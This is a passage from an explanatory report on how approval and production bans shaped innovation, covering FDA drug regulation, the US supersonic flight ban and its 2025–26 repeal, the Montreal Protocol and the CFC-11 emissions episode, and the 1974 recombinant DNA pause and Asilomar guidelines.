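| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the benefit is real and outweighs the harm | An application to sell the drug |
| Review | Patients still in trials | Whether the evidence satisfies the FDA | The FDA's written approval |
| After sale | Anyone with a prescription | Rare or slow-acting harms | Continued reports to the FDA |

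A company needs the FDA's clearance at only two of these steps, the first human trial and sale. The trial can begin if the agency doesn't object, but sale requires its explicit approval. The company doesn't need a separate approval for each trial phase, but the FDA can stop a trial with a clinical hold whenever it sees a safety problem. Congress has kept edited human embryos out of American clinics by barring the FDA from considering applications for human trials that involve them.

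Testing a drug in stages lets companies learn about its dangers from a few dozen people before they expose thousands. The testing also takes years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

### How the gate influences earlier work

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the fullest account of this influence in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. He argues that the agency's veto over sale gives it power over nearly everything that happens before it. To avoid running a large trial that the FDA will not accept, companies ask officials in advance and design the trial to suit them. In his account, the agency even shaped how scientists think about testing. Drug researchers around the world now divide testing into three phases, a division that comes from rules the FDA issued in 1963.

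A vaccine dispute in February 2026 shows how much the FDA's standard can affect the design of a trial. Moderna had tested a new flu vaccine against an FDA-approved one. The agency refused to review the application because, it said, the comparison vaccine was not the best available. Moderna's chief executive replied that officials had discussed and agreed to the study before it began. A week later the FDA accepted the application on condition that Moderna run a further study in older adults after approval, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. Other vaccine makers could learn from the dispute which comparison vaccine to choose, and that the FDA might not keep to an agreement about a trial.

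The evidence standard also influences which drugs companies abandon. Suppose a final trial costs $100 million and gives a drug an even chance of approval. The company needs to expect more than $200 million in profit from an approved drug to make the trial worthwhile. If the FDA asks for two such trials, the threshold rises to more than $400 million, even if the chance of success stays the same. Some drugs will fall short because they don't work very well, and others because too few people have the disease.

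After 1962, doctors began to call drugs for rare diseases "orphans", since no company would pay for the trials that the new law required. Congress responded in 1983 with tax credits for the trials and seven years without competition for any company that got an orphan drug approved. The law had discouraged companies from developing these drugs so strongly that Congress had to pay to reverse the effect, even though the law had never forbidden anyone to study rare diseases.

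The FDA's rejection rate is a poor measure of how strict the agency is. It rejects only a minority of applications, but companies drop most weak candidates before applying, often without announcing it, and nobody can count the drugs that chemists never tried to make.

### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate the loss in 1973. He counted "new chemical entities", drugs whose single active compound had never been on the market before. These included nearly all the important advances. He also counted other new products, most of which were combinations of existing drugs. Rounded to whole numbers, the yearly averages were:

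| Years | All new products per year | New chemical entities among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 342 | 39 |
| 1955–58 | 394 | 42 |
| 1959–62 | 283 | 44 |
| 1963–66 | 137 | 17 |
| 1967–70 | 84 | 15 |

The fall after 1962 is obvious, but something other than the law might have caused it. Peltzman therefore built a model of how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that they want more drugs on the market when they expect to sell more, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. In simplified form:

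new drugs this year = a + b × (recent prescriptions) + c × (recent spending on doctors) − k × (drugs already introduced)

The first two quantities are logarithms of three-year averages centred two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962. It explained 80 percent of the variation, and k was 0.67, meaning that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. With the figures for prescriptions and doctors after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, almost exactly the earlier average, but companies introduced about 16. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

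Britain did not require proof of effectiveness at the time, so it provides a rough comparison. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one introduced in Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 0.52 from 1966 to 1971.

To judge whether patients were better off, Peltzman compared the money the law saved them on useless drugs with the benefit they lost from good drugs that never appeared. He valued both by what buyers were willing to pay, and checked the answer against expert ratings of the drugs. He concluded that the losses far exceeded the savings, and that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. His estimate leaves out drug safety, so it does not count any disasters that the new rules on trials prevented.

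### Was the law to blame?

Peltzman's result depends heavily on his model's prediction that drug introductions would have recovered without the law. Annual introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The later average of about 16 is a much smaller fall from 27 than from the level the model predicted. Peltzman could reply that the model also explained the drop before 1962, using only sales and the number of drugs already on the market. But an equation fitted to fifteen observations can match the past closely and still predict badly, particularly if research was becoming harder.

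The fall in new drugs after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962 may have had other causes. FDA officials noted that new drugs had become rarer in other countries too. Chemists had already found many of the easier antibiotics, hormones and tranquillisers in the 1940s and 1950s. Thalidomide had also made companies and doctors everywhere more cautious, so they might have tested new drugs for longer even without the new law.

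Peltzman's British figures, combined with his American totals, imply that introductions of new drugs also fell in Britain, by roughly a fifth. He argued that the American law was partly responsible for this fall too, because British companies sold in the United States and would drop a drug that could not repay the cost of American trials. If he was right, comparing the two countries understates the law's effect. But the British fall could equally mean that some of the American decline had nothing to do with the law.

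Later economists compared how many new drugs the American and British industries produced for a given amount of research spending. During the 1960s that number fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the US law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but considerably smaller than Peltzman claimed.

The other dispute was over which drugs were missing. If they were mostly weak copies of existing products, patients lost little, and the FDA maintained that important new drugs were arriving about as often as before. Peltzman replied that the law did not separate useless drugs from useful ones very well. But his valuation assumes that doctors eventually learn which drugs work, and Kefauver's hearings had been about how badly they learned this when companies supplied most of their information. The FDA later found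 many ineffective products, some of which had been on sale for twenty years, which supports Kefauver on this point.

The law probably reduced the number of new drugs substantially, though by less than Peltzman thought, and some of the lost drugs would have been useful. It is harder to say whether patients were worse off overall, because nobody knows how many dangerous drugs the trials kept from reaching them.

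### From a drug lag to faster reviews

Critics called the wait for medicines already available abroad the "drug lag". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, development times grew from a couple of years in the early 1960s to most of a decade by 1976, while the cost of a new drug rose at least tenfold, to an estimated $24 million. Inflation and more elaborate science account for part of the increase in cost.

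Slow approval can deprive patients of lifesaving drugs, but it can also protect them from harmful ones. Practolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain in 1970, and American critics said patients in the United States were dying for lack of it. It turned out to damage some users' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Other heart drugs of the same family did save lives after heart attacks, and the United States was slow to approve them for that purpose.

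In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the agency agreed to review deadlines. Reviews that had often taken more than two years soon took about one. In the 2000s the FDA usually finished its first review of a new drug sooner than regulators in Europe or Canada, and most drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first. The old lag was therefore largely a matter of staffing and procedure, which Congress could fix without lowering the standard of evidence. Faster reviews did not shorten the trials, which take up most of the development time.

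In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last weeks before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. Reviewers who were short of time seem to have approved some drugs without resolving their doubts.

### One trial or two

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled investigations. The FDA long interpreted the plural "investigations" to mean at least two successful trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial could be enough if other evidence supported it, and approvals based on one trial gradually became common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval has been one.

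In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of vaccines and biological drugs, Vinay Prasad, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally ask for one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory proof of how the drug works. It would still ask for more if a drug's mechanism was vague or the trial had flaws. They noted that single trials already supported most approvals of cancer drugs, but that companies were unsure where else one would be enough. A late-stage trial costs between $30 million and $150 million, and they expected the change to bring a "surge in drug development".

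Their article also gives the statistical case for the old rule of requiring two trials. If a company tests a substance that does nothing, a single trial has a 250 in 10,000 chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that two trials both wrongly favour it is about 6 in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). Prasad and Makary replied that companies no longer test substances without knowing whether they do anything, since biologists usually know what a drug does in the body before the final trial.

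The second trial matters more when fewer of the candidate drugs work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter final trials, and each trial passes nine in ten of those that work and one in 40 of those that don't. If 500 work, one trial passes 450 effective drugs and 12 or 13 ineffective ones, while two trials pass 405 effective drugs and almost no ineffective ones, so dropping the second trial looks sensible. If only 100 work, one trial passes 90 effective drugs and 22 or 23 ineffective ones, so about a fifth of the approved drugs would be ineffective. Confirmatory evidence could screen out many of these, but only if reviewers apply it strictly. Dr Deva Puranam, an industry adviser quoted by European Pharmaceutical Review, worried that chance results would be mistaken for breakthroughs.

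Makary and Prasad, who have since left the FDA, had announced the change in a medical journal rather than through the agency's formal process, and former senior officials objected to this in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). In June 2026 the FDA published a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), which explains how companies in any field of medicine can rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence.

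The FDA's revised draft guidance on "substantial evidence" treats a single trial as a routine way to win approval but does not make it the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). The acting commissioner wrote in a letter that the agency's policies were in its guidance database and that an earlier article had not stated FDA policy. The guidance was still a draft in August, and even a final version would not bind the agency. A company planning a trial that will report in 2030 has to guess what officials will want then, and may run two trials to be safe.

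The FDA also has no permanent commissioner. On 30 November 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, after the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post. Some analysts expect that post to stay vacant for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

A second change concerns treatments for genetic diseases caused by mutations so rare that a therapy may suit only a handful of patients, or one, which makes ordinary trials impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) reports that the FDA issued draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" route for these individualised therapies on 23 February 2026. In outline, a developer would show that the therapy corrects the known cause of the disease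 and that patients do better than the disease's usual course would predict. Scientists can already make some of these therapies, but companies have had little reason to invest in them without a realistic way to sell them.

### What the gate does not control

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others, which is known as off-label use. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide, under strict controls to prevent pregnancies, for a painful complication of leprosy. Few Americans have leprosy, and most of the patients who took the drug had cancer, chiefly multiple myeloma. The FDA did not approve it for multiple myeloma until 2006.

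*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, treats off-label prescribing as a test of what would happen if drugmakers did not have to prove effectiveness. The test is imperfect, because every off-label drug has already passed trials for safety and for effectiveness in some other use. The results are also not very reassuring, because about a fifth of American prescriptions in 2001 were off-label and most of those uses had little or no scientific support.

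A national approval requirement also leaves companies free to go abroad. In the 1970s American firms often introduced a new drug in several other countries first. US law then barred them from exporting drugs that the FDA had not approved, so they built factories overseas to make them. More recently, early trials have moved abroad. China overtook the United States in its share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*, the former FDA official Harpreet Singh says that companies find it quicker and cheaper to start in China, Australia or Spain.

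In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot to bring some of these trials back. Companies can submit their applications in pieces and get comments as they go. The pilot doesn't change the agency's legal standards or its power to stop a trial, according to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*. Singh says most delays in early trials arise at the hospitals that run them rather than at the FDA, so the pilot may not help much.

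A company that hopes to sell a drug in the United States, the world's most profitable drug market, will usually design the later trials to satisfy the FDA, wherever they take place. The approval requirement therefore has some influence over research in countries where the agency has no legal authority, much as Peltzman suspected it did in Britain.

Sellers who never seek approval are harder to influence. Websites sell unapproved peptides, small protein fragments that people inject to lose weight or heal injuries, under labels such as "for research use only". The wording resembles the investigational labels of the 1950s, but it does not legally protect a seller who knows that customers will inject the product. In the early 2000s an American chemist designed THG, a steroid that drug tests could not detect, and a California laboratory supplied it to leading athletes. Anti-doping scientists identified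 it only after a coach sent them a used syringe in 2003.

Requiring approval before sale has the least effect on developers who don't need customers. A government laboratory working on a nerve agent files no application because it isn't selling anything. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" would have to deal with the same gap, since a company can use an AI system for its own work without selling it. Armed forces can also ask for exemptions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon wanted soldiers to take pyridostigmine, a pill that might protect them from nerve gas but which the FDA had not approved for that purpose. The agency agreed to waive the requirement that soldiers consent, and about 250,000 American troops took the drug.

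## What happened to commercial products whose use or production was banned?

Aircraft makers and chemical companies, like drug companies, need customers, so a rule that takes away their customers may stop work that is still legal. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while letting people keep the refrigerators and air conditioners that already contained them. Factories have largely stopped making the most harmful of these chemicals, and the production ban clearly caused much of that change. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land but let companies go on designing and building the aircraft. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003, but the ban's part in that is harder to establish.

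### Sonic booms and the 1973 rule

An aircraft flying faster than sound (above Mach 1) trails a shock wave, which people hear as a boom along its route. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months to see whether residents would get used to them. They did not, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* The share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent, and the agency received more than 5,000 damage claims.

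By then the US government was funding a supersonic airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded a campaign to stop it. Environmental groups joined him, as did economists who doubted the aircraft would ever pay for itself. Airlines also had doubts because they had just invested heavily in ordinary jets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights*. Congress cut off the funding in 1971.

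The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight in April 1970 and published the final rule in March 1973. The rule barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States or its territorial waters without special authorisation. *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973) noted that the rule, which took effect on 27 April, put the burden of proof on the aircraft's backers rather than the public.

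The FAA explained in the Federal Register that it limited speed rather than noise because nobody could yet say how strong a boom was acceptable, and because pilots had an instrument that showed their speed but no way of telling what people below them heard. Some commenters wanted the agency to forbid test flights as well. It refused, writing that abandoning a new technology was "not a rational substitute for its controlled growth", and allowed tests in designated areas if companies could not properly do them offshore.

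Another commenter warned that this permission would be of little use, because nobody would finance the designs, models and prototype a company would need before it could begin to find out whether the finished aircraft would be allowed to fly. The FAA replied that companies should weigh the risk against the size of the market.

### Did the rule stop supersonic airliners?

The order of events counts against the simplest version of the claim. Congress cut off funding for the American airliner two years before the rule. Pan Am and TWA, the two American airlines that mattered most to Concorde's prospects, gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, two months before the rule and nine months before the Arab oil embargo. But the FAA had proposed the rule in 1970, before both decisions, so Congress and the airlines knew a ban was likely. Public anger about booms probably contributed to both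 the funding vote and the rule.

Concorde also had problems that changing the rule would not have solved. According to the Congressional Research Service, it used almost three times as much fuel per passenger-mile as ordinary jets. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* puts its fuel use at three and a half times that of a Boeing 747. Rising oil prices then deterred other possible buyers. Britain and France built twenty Concordes and sold fourteen, all to their own state airlines. Tickets cost about twice the first-class fare on a slower aircraft, and many flights were less than half full. The airlines made a profit in some years, but only because the two governments had paid to develop the aircraft.

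Bans on supersonic flight made these problems worse. Governments reportedly closed nearly half of Concorde's planned routes, so the aircraft spent too little time in the air. With more routes, airlines might have ordered more aircraft, which would have spread the development cost over a larger fleet. This is the best argument that the American rule mattered, although extra routes probably could not have made up for the fuel bill.

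The Soviet Union allowed its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, to fly over land. It carried passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata for about seven months in 1977 and 1978. The aircraft was unreliable, so its failure is weak evidence of how a reliable one would have done. A 1990s project by NASA and Boeing is a more useful comparison. They worked on a 300-seat airliner that would fly supersonically only over oceans, as the rule allowed. NASA ended the programme in 1999, after Boeing had cut its own spending because it did not think it could yet build a profitable aircraft.

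The rule therefore seems to have done less to end the Concorde generation than to discourage a successor, especially a quieter one. The FAA had limited speed rather than noise, so even an aircraft that made no boom could not legally have flown faster than sound over the United States. A manufacturer would have had to build the aircraft first and hope that the agency changed the rule.

### A revival under the ban

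Companies took that gamble well before the government moved to lift the ban. By 2018 three American start-ups, Boom, Aerion and Spike, were designing supersonic airliners or business jets. Japan Airlines had invested $10 million in Boom and taken options on twenty aircraft. In 2021 the FAA simplified the application process for test flights, citing "renewed interest" in supersonic aircraft, but kept the ban. Aerion ran out of money the same year.

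Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025. The following month it flew supersonically without a sonic boom reaching the ground. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warmer air lower down, which bends the shock waves back upwards if the aircraft flies high enough and not too fast. Boom's planned airliner would have to stay between Mach 1.1 and 1.3 to use this technique, according to Aerospace America, although it could reach Mach 1.7 over the sea.

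On 6 June 2025, after these flights, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The revival came before the order, but perhaps not before investors expected a change. In 2018 Congress had told the FAA to review every two years whether to lift the ban.

The order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban and two years to set final noise standards. The FAA missed the first deadline, 3 December 2025, and published a proposal on 2 July 2026, with comments due by 17 August, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). As of June, a bill to the same effect had passed the House of Representatives and was waiting for a Senate vote.

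The FAA's proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom's pressure at ground level. The maximum would be 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. This suits Boom's technique, but it would exclude aircraft that soften the boom into a quieter thump if the pressure exceeded the limit. NASA is testing that approach with its X-59, which first went supersonic in June 2026. The proposal also leaves out noise at take-off and landing, so the FAA did not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of an aircraft design based on this rule alone.

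Repeal would give Boom more routes, but the company still has to pay for the aircraft. In 2018 it hoped to deliver its first airliner as early as 2025, but it now aims for 2029. Its founder, Blake Scholl, says profits from selling gas turbines to data centres will fund development. Boom Supersonic's *FlyBy* announced the first complete turbine core in October 2026. Other developers still rely on test permits. Hermeus asked in January 2026 to fly an unmanned aircraft supersonically over a missile range in New Mexico, according to an FAA notice (2026).

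### Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) worked well and were neither flammable nor toxic, so companies used them to cool refrigerators, fill spray cans, make insulating foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

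The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in September 1987, originally required richer countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the century. Later meetings turned this into a complete phase-out and added more chemicals. The treaty defines its two main quantities as follows:

production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount turned into other chemicals

consumption = production + imports − exports

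Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of a CFC, destroys 50 and turns 200 into other chemicals. Its production counts as 750 tonnes. If it also imports 100 tonnes and exports 300, its consumption counts as 550 tonnes. Officials then multiply each figure by a number that reflects how much ozone the chemical destroys, which is 1 for CFC-11 and 0.055 for HCFC-22, a common substitute. If the chemical were HCFC-22, the 550 tonnes would count as about 30.

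Consumption here means the new supply reaching a country, which can differ greatly from what people there use. Continuing to run a refrigerator filled in 1990 adds nothing to the total. Recycled gas does not count as production, and gas inside an imported refrigerator does not count as an import. Because of these rules, owners did not have to scrap equipment early, but old machines and foam would go on leaking for decades.

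Developing countries whose yearly consumption of the original chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person got more time. The phase-outs took effect at the start of these years:

| Chemicals | Main uses | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Cooling, foam, sprays, cleaning | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal | 1996 | 2015 |
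| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil and cargo | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Temporary substitutes for CFCs | 2020, with a little for repairs until 2030 | 2030, with a little for repairs until 2040 |

Governments could get exemptions for essential uses. The best known was for asthma inhalers, which relied on CFCs until companies had developed and tested replacements. Farmers could apply to keep using methyl bromide where they had no practical alternative, and its use to kill pests in cargo is still exempt. Since 1991, richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones convert their factories.

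The treaty gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell the chemicals to them or import refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from them. Non-members that showed they met the same limits were exempt. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, but the trade measures were only part of the reason, since poorer countries also joined to get money from the fund.

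Substitutes made the deadlines easier to meet, and the prospect of regulation helped encourage their development. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, because they would have cost more than CFCs and no rule required customers to buy them. The company resumed the work in 1986, when international limits looked likely, and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Many electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water instead of CFCs, or avoid cleaning them altogether.

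Some of the replacements for CFCs caused new problems. HCFCs damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut them as well.

Compliance with the CFC ban was good but incomplete. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production and kept making CFCs until the end of 2000, when foreign donors helped pay to close the factories. In the 1990s smugglers brought new CFCs into the United States labelled as recycled CFCs, which were legal to import. Demand was strong because millions of cars still had air conditioners that needed CFCs.

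### The hidden CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for uses that release it. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the gas were rising, based on air samples from remote sites around the world.

The method estimates emissions from changes in the total amount of gas in the atmosphere. The atmosphere held a little over five million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight breaks down about two percent of it each year, or roughly 100,000 tonnes. The total was falling by only about half that amount, so around 50,000 tonnes must have been entering the air each year. Leaks from old foam and equipment could account for this. After 2012, however, the fall slowed sharply. Montzka's team calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. They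 considered whether builders might be demolishing old insulated buildings faster, but thought that new production was more likely. Their data suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand foam companies and found only a handful using it. The few illegal production sites they found were much too small to explain the rise.

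Better evidence about the location came in May 2019 from Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues. They used roughly hourly measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 levels rose sharply when the wind came from eastern China. The team ran weather models backwards and estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world have no station downwind.

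Montzka's team reported in 2021 that global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to their level before the rise. Measurements from the Asian stations showed a similar fall in eastern China. The timing suggests that the exposure of the emissions and the Chinese crackdown worked, though nobody has published a full account of who made the gas.

The episode shows that outsiders can check a production ban without entering a factory if the product escapes into the air and scientists can recognise it there. But CFC-11 was a favourable case because it lasts for about fifty years and has no natural source. Even so, emissions had been rising for several years before scientists published the finding. Leaks from old foam made the new gas harder to notice, and some of the new gas remains in foam inside buildings, where it will leak slowly for decades.

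### When developers need the revenue

The supersonic rule was hardest on companies that depended on private money. It covered only civil aircraft, so air forces kept their supersonic fighters. Concorde entered service three years after the rule because two governments had already paid for it. Private companies had to persuade investors without being able to promise them supersonic routes across America. They were still allowed to develop the aircraft but had little reason to without that market, as with drugs for rare diseases.

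CFC makers were in a better position than investors in supersonic airliners, who earned nothing when passengers took ordinary jets instead. After the CFC ban, customers still needed refrigerators and insulation, and CFC makers could sell them substitutes for the banned chemicals. DuPont therefore had a commercial reason to accept a worldwide ban, which would also stop rivals from undercutting its new products. Small foam makers competing on price, however, had a reason to cheat, because CFC-11 cost them less than any legal alternative.

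## Why was the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA obeyed?

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain genetic experiments. No law backed the request, and there were no inspectors. The experiments could have made careers, yet historians know of nobody who went ahead with them during the seven-month pause. By contrast, some foam makers broke the CFC ban, which was law, to save money. The 1974 pause applied to research itself, the stage that diplomats had left out of the Biological Weapons Convention two years earlier.

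### Joining DNA from different organisms

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut the molecule at particular sequences and often leave short "sticky" ends. Pieces with matching ends can pair up even if they come from different organisms, and another enzyme then joins them to form recombinant DNA. To copy a piece of foreign DNA, a biologist can attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own.

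In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and their colleagues showed that they could move DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, first genes for antibiotic resistance and then frog DNA. Biologists could now study one animal gene at a time, and might eventually get bacteria to make human hormones.

Researchers worried about using *E. coli* because it lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had planned to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells. In June 1971, Berg's student Janet Mertz told Robert Pollack about the plan while he was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Pollack feared that the bacteria might give people cancer, as he and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that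 should not be done?* (2022). He telephoned Berg, who eventually dropped the experiment. That summer Berg also discussed the hazards with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate.

Cohen and Boyer's method made such experiments much easier. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other laboratories wrote to ask for plasmids, and some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Participants at a conference in June 1973 had already asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy asked Berg to chair a committee, which met in April 1974 and decided to call for a pause.

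### What the letter asked for

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

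The letter was more lenient about DNA from animals themselves. It asked scientists to weigh carefully any plan to put this DNA into bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. It did not ask for restraint on other work, such as putting plant genes into bacteria or moving harmless genes between bacterial strains. Some of the signatories had already put fruit-fly DNA into *E. coli*, and they could continue.

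"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", the 1974 letter that called for the pause, admitted that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the following year. The pause therefore had a condition for ending it and a rough date for scientists to discuss whether they had met that condition.

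### Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers invited about 150 people, sixty of them from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and sixteen reporters who had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

The participants had to decide how to measure a danger without doing the dangerous experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, describing the problem as "concentric circles of ignorance". The participants settled on containment, which allowed scientists to do most experiments if they took precautions that matched the estimated risk.

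The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. The lowest required scientists to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, and the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. Riskier experiments also required bacteria too weak to multiply outside the laboratory. The statement recommended strict standards at first, which scientists could change as they learned more. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with toxin genes or genes from highly dangerous germs, and those that used more than ten litres of culture to make something potentially harmful.

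NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft as its interim rules as soon as the meeting ended. The rules allowed scientists to join animal-virus DNA to plasmids, which they had been asked to defer in the 1974 letter, but only with weakened bacteria that nobody had finished developing. These experiments therefore had to wait much longer than seven months.

### One experiment under the 1976 rules

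NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains how they combined a physical level (P) with a biological one (EK, after the K12 strain of *E. coli*):

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
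| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility built for maximum containment |
| EK1 | The standard K12 strain, which does not normally settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened version, which passes laboratory tests of its inability to survive elsewhere |
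| EK3 | An EK2 version that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

To qualify as EK2, the bacteria and plasmid together had to let no more than one in 100 million copies of a test gene survive outside special laboratory conditions. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so about ten copies at most should survive a spill of that size.

A biologist looking for a chicken gene in 1977 would usually start with a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all the bird's DNA and putting the fragments into bacteria. This required P3 and EK2, because some fragments might contain unknown harmful genes, such as those of a hidden virus. If the biologist first purified the wanted fragment to 99 percent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the biologist had isolated bacteria carrying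 the gene and shown that they were harmless, P2 and EK1 were enough.

The same shotgun experiment with monkey DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. In January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so a biologist needed access to one of the few P4 laboratories. Few scientists could do the experiment, even though the guidelines permitted it.

Scientists applying for grants had to estimate the hazard of their experiments and describe their precautions. A committee at their institution certified the facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked the hazard estimate along with the science.

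### Why scientists complied

The evidence that everyone obeyed the pause is good but indirect. Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for an American bioethics commission, that he knew of no violation of the voluntary phase. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed", although many scientists had protested it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so someone could have broken the pause in secret.

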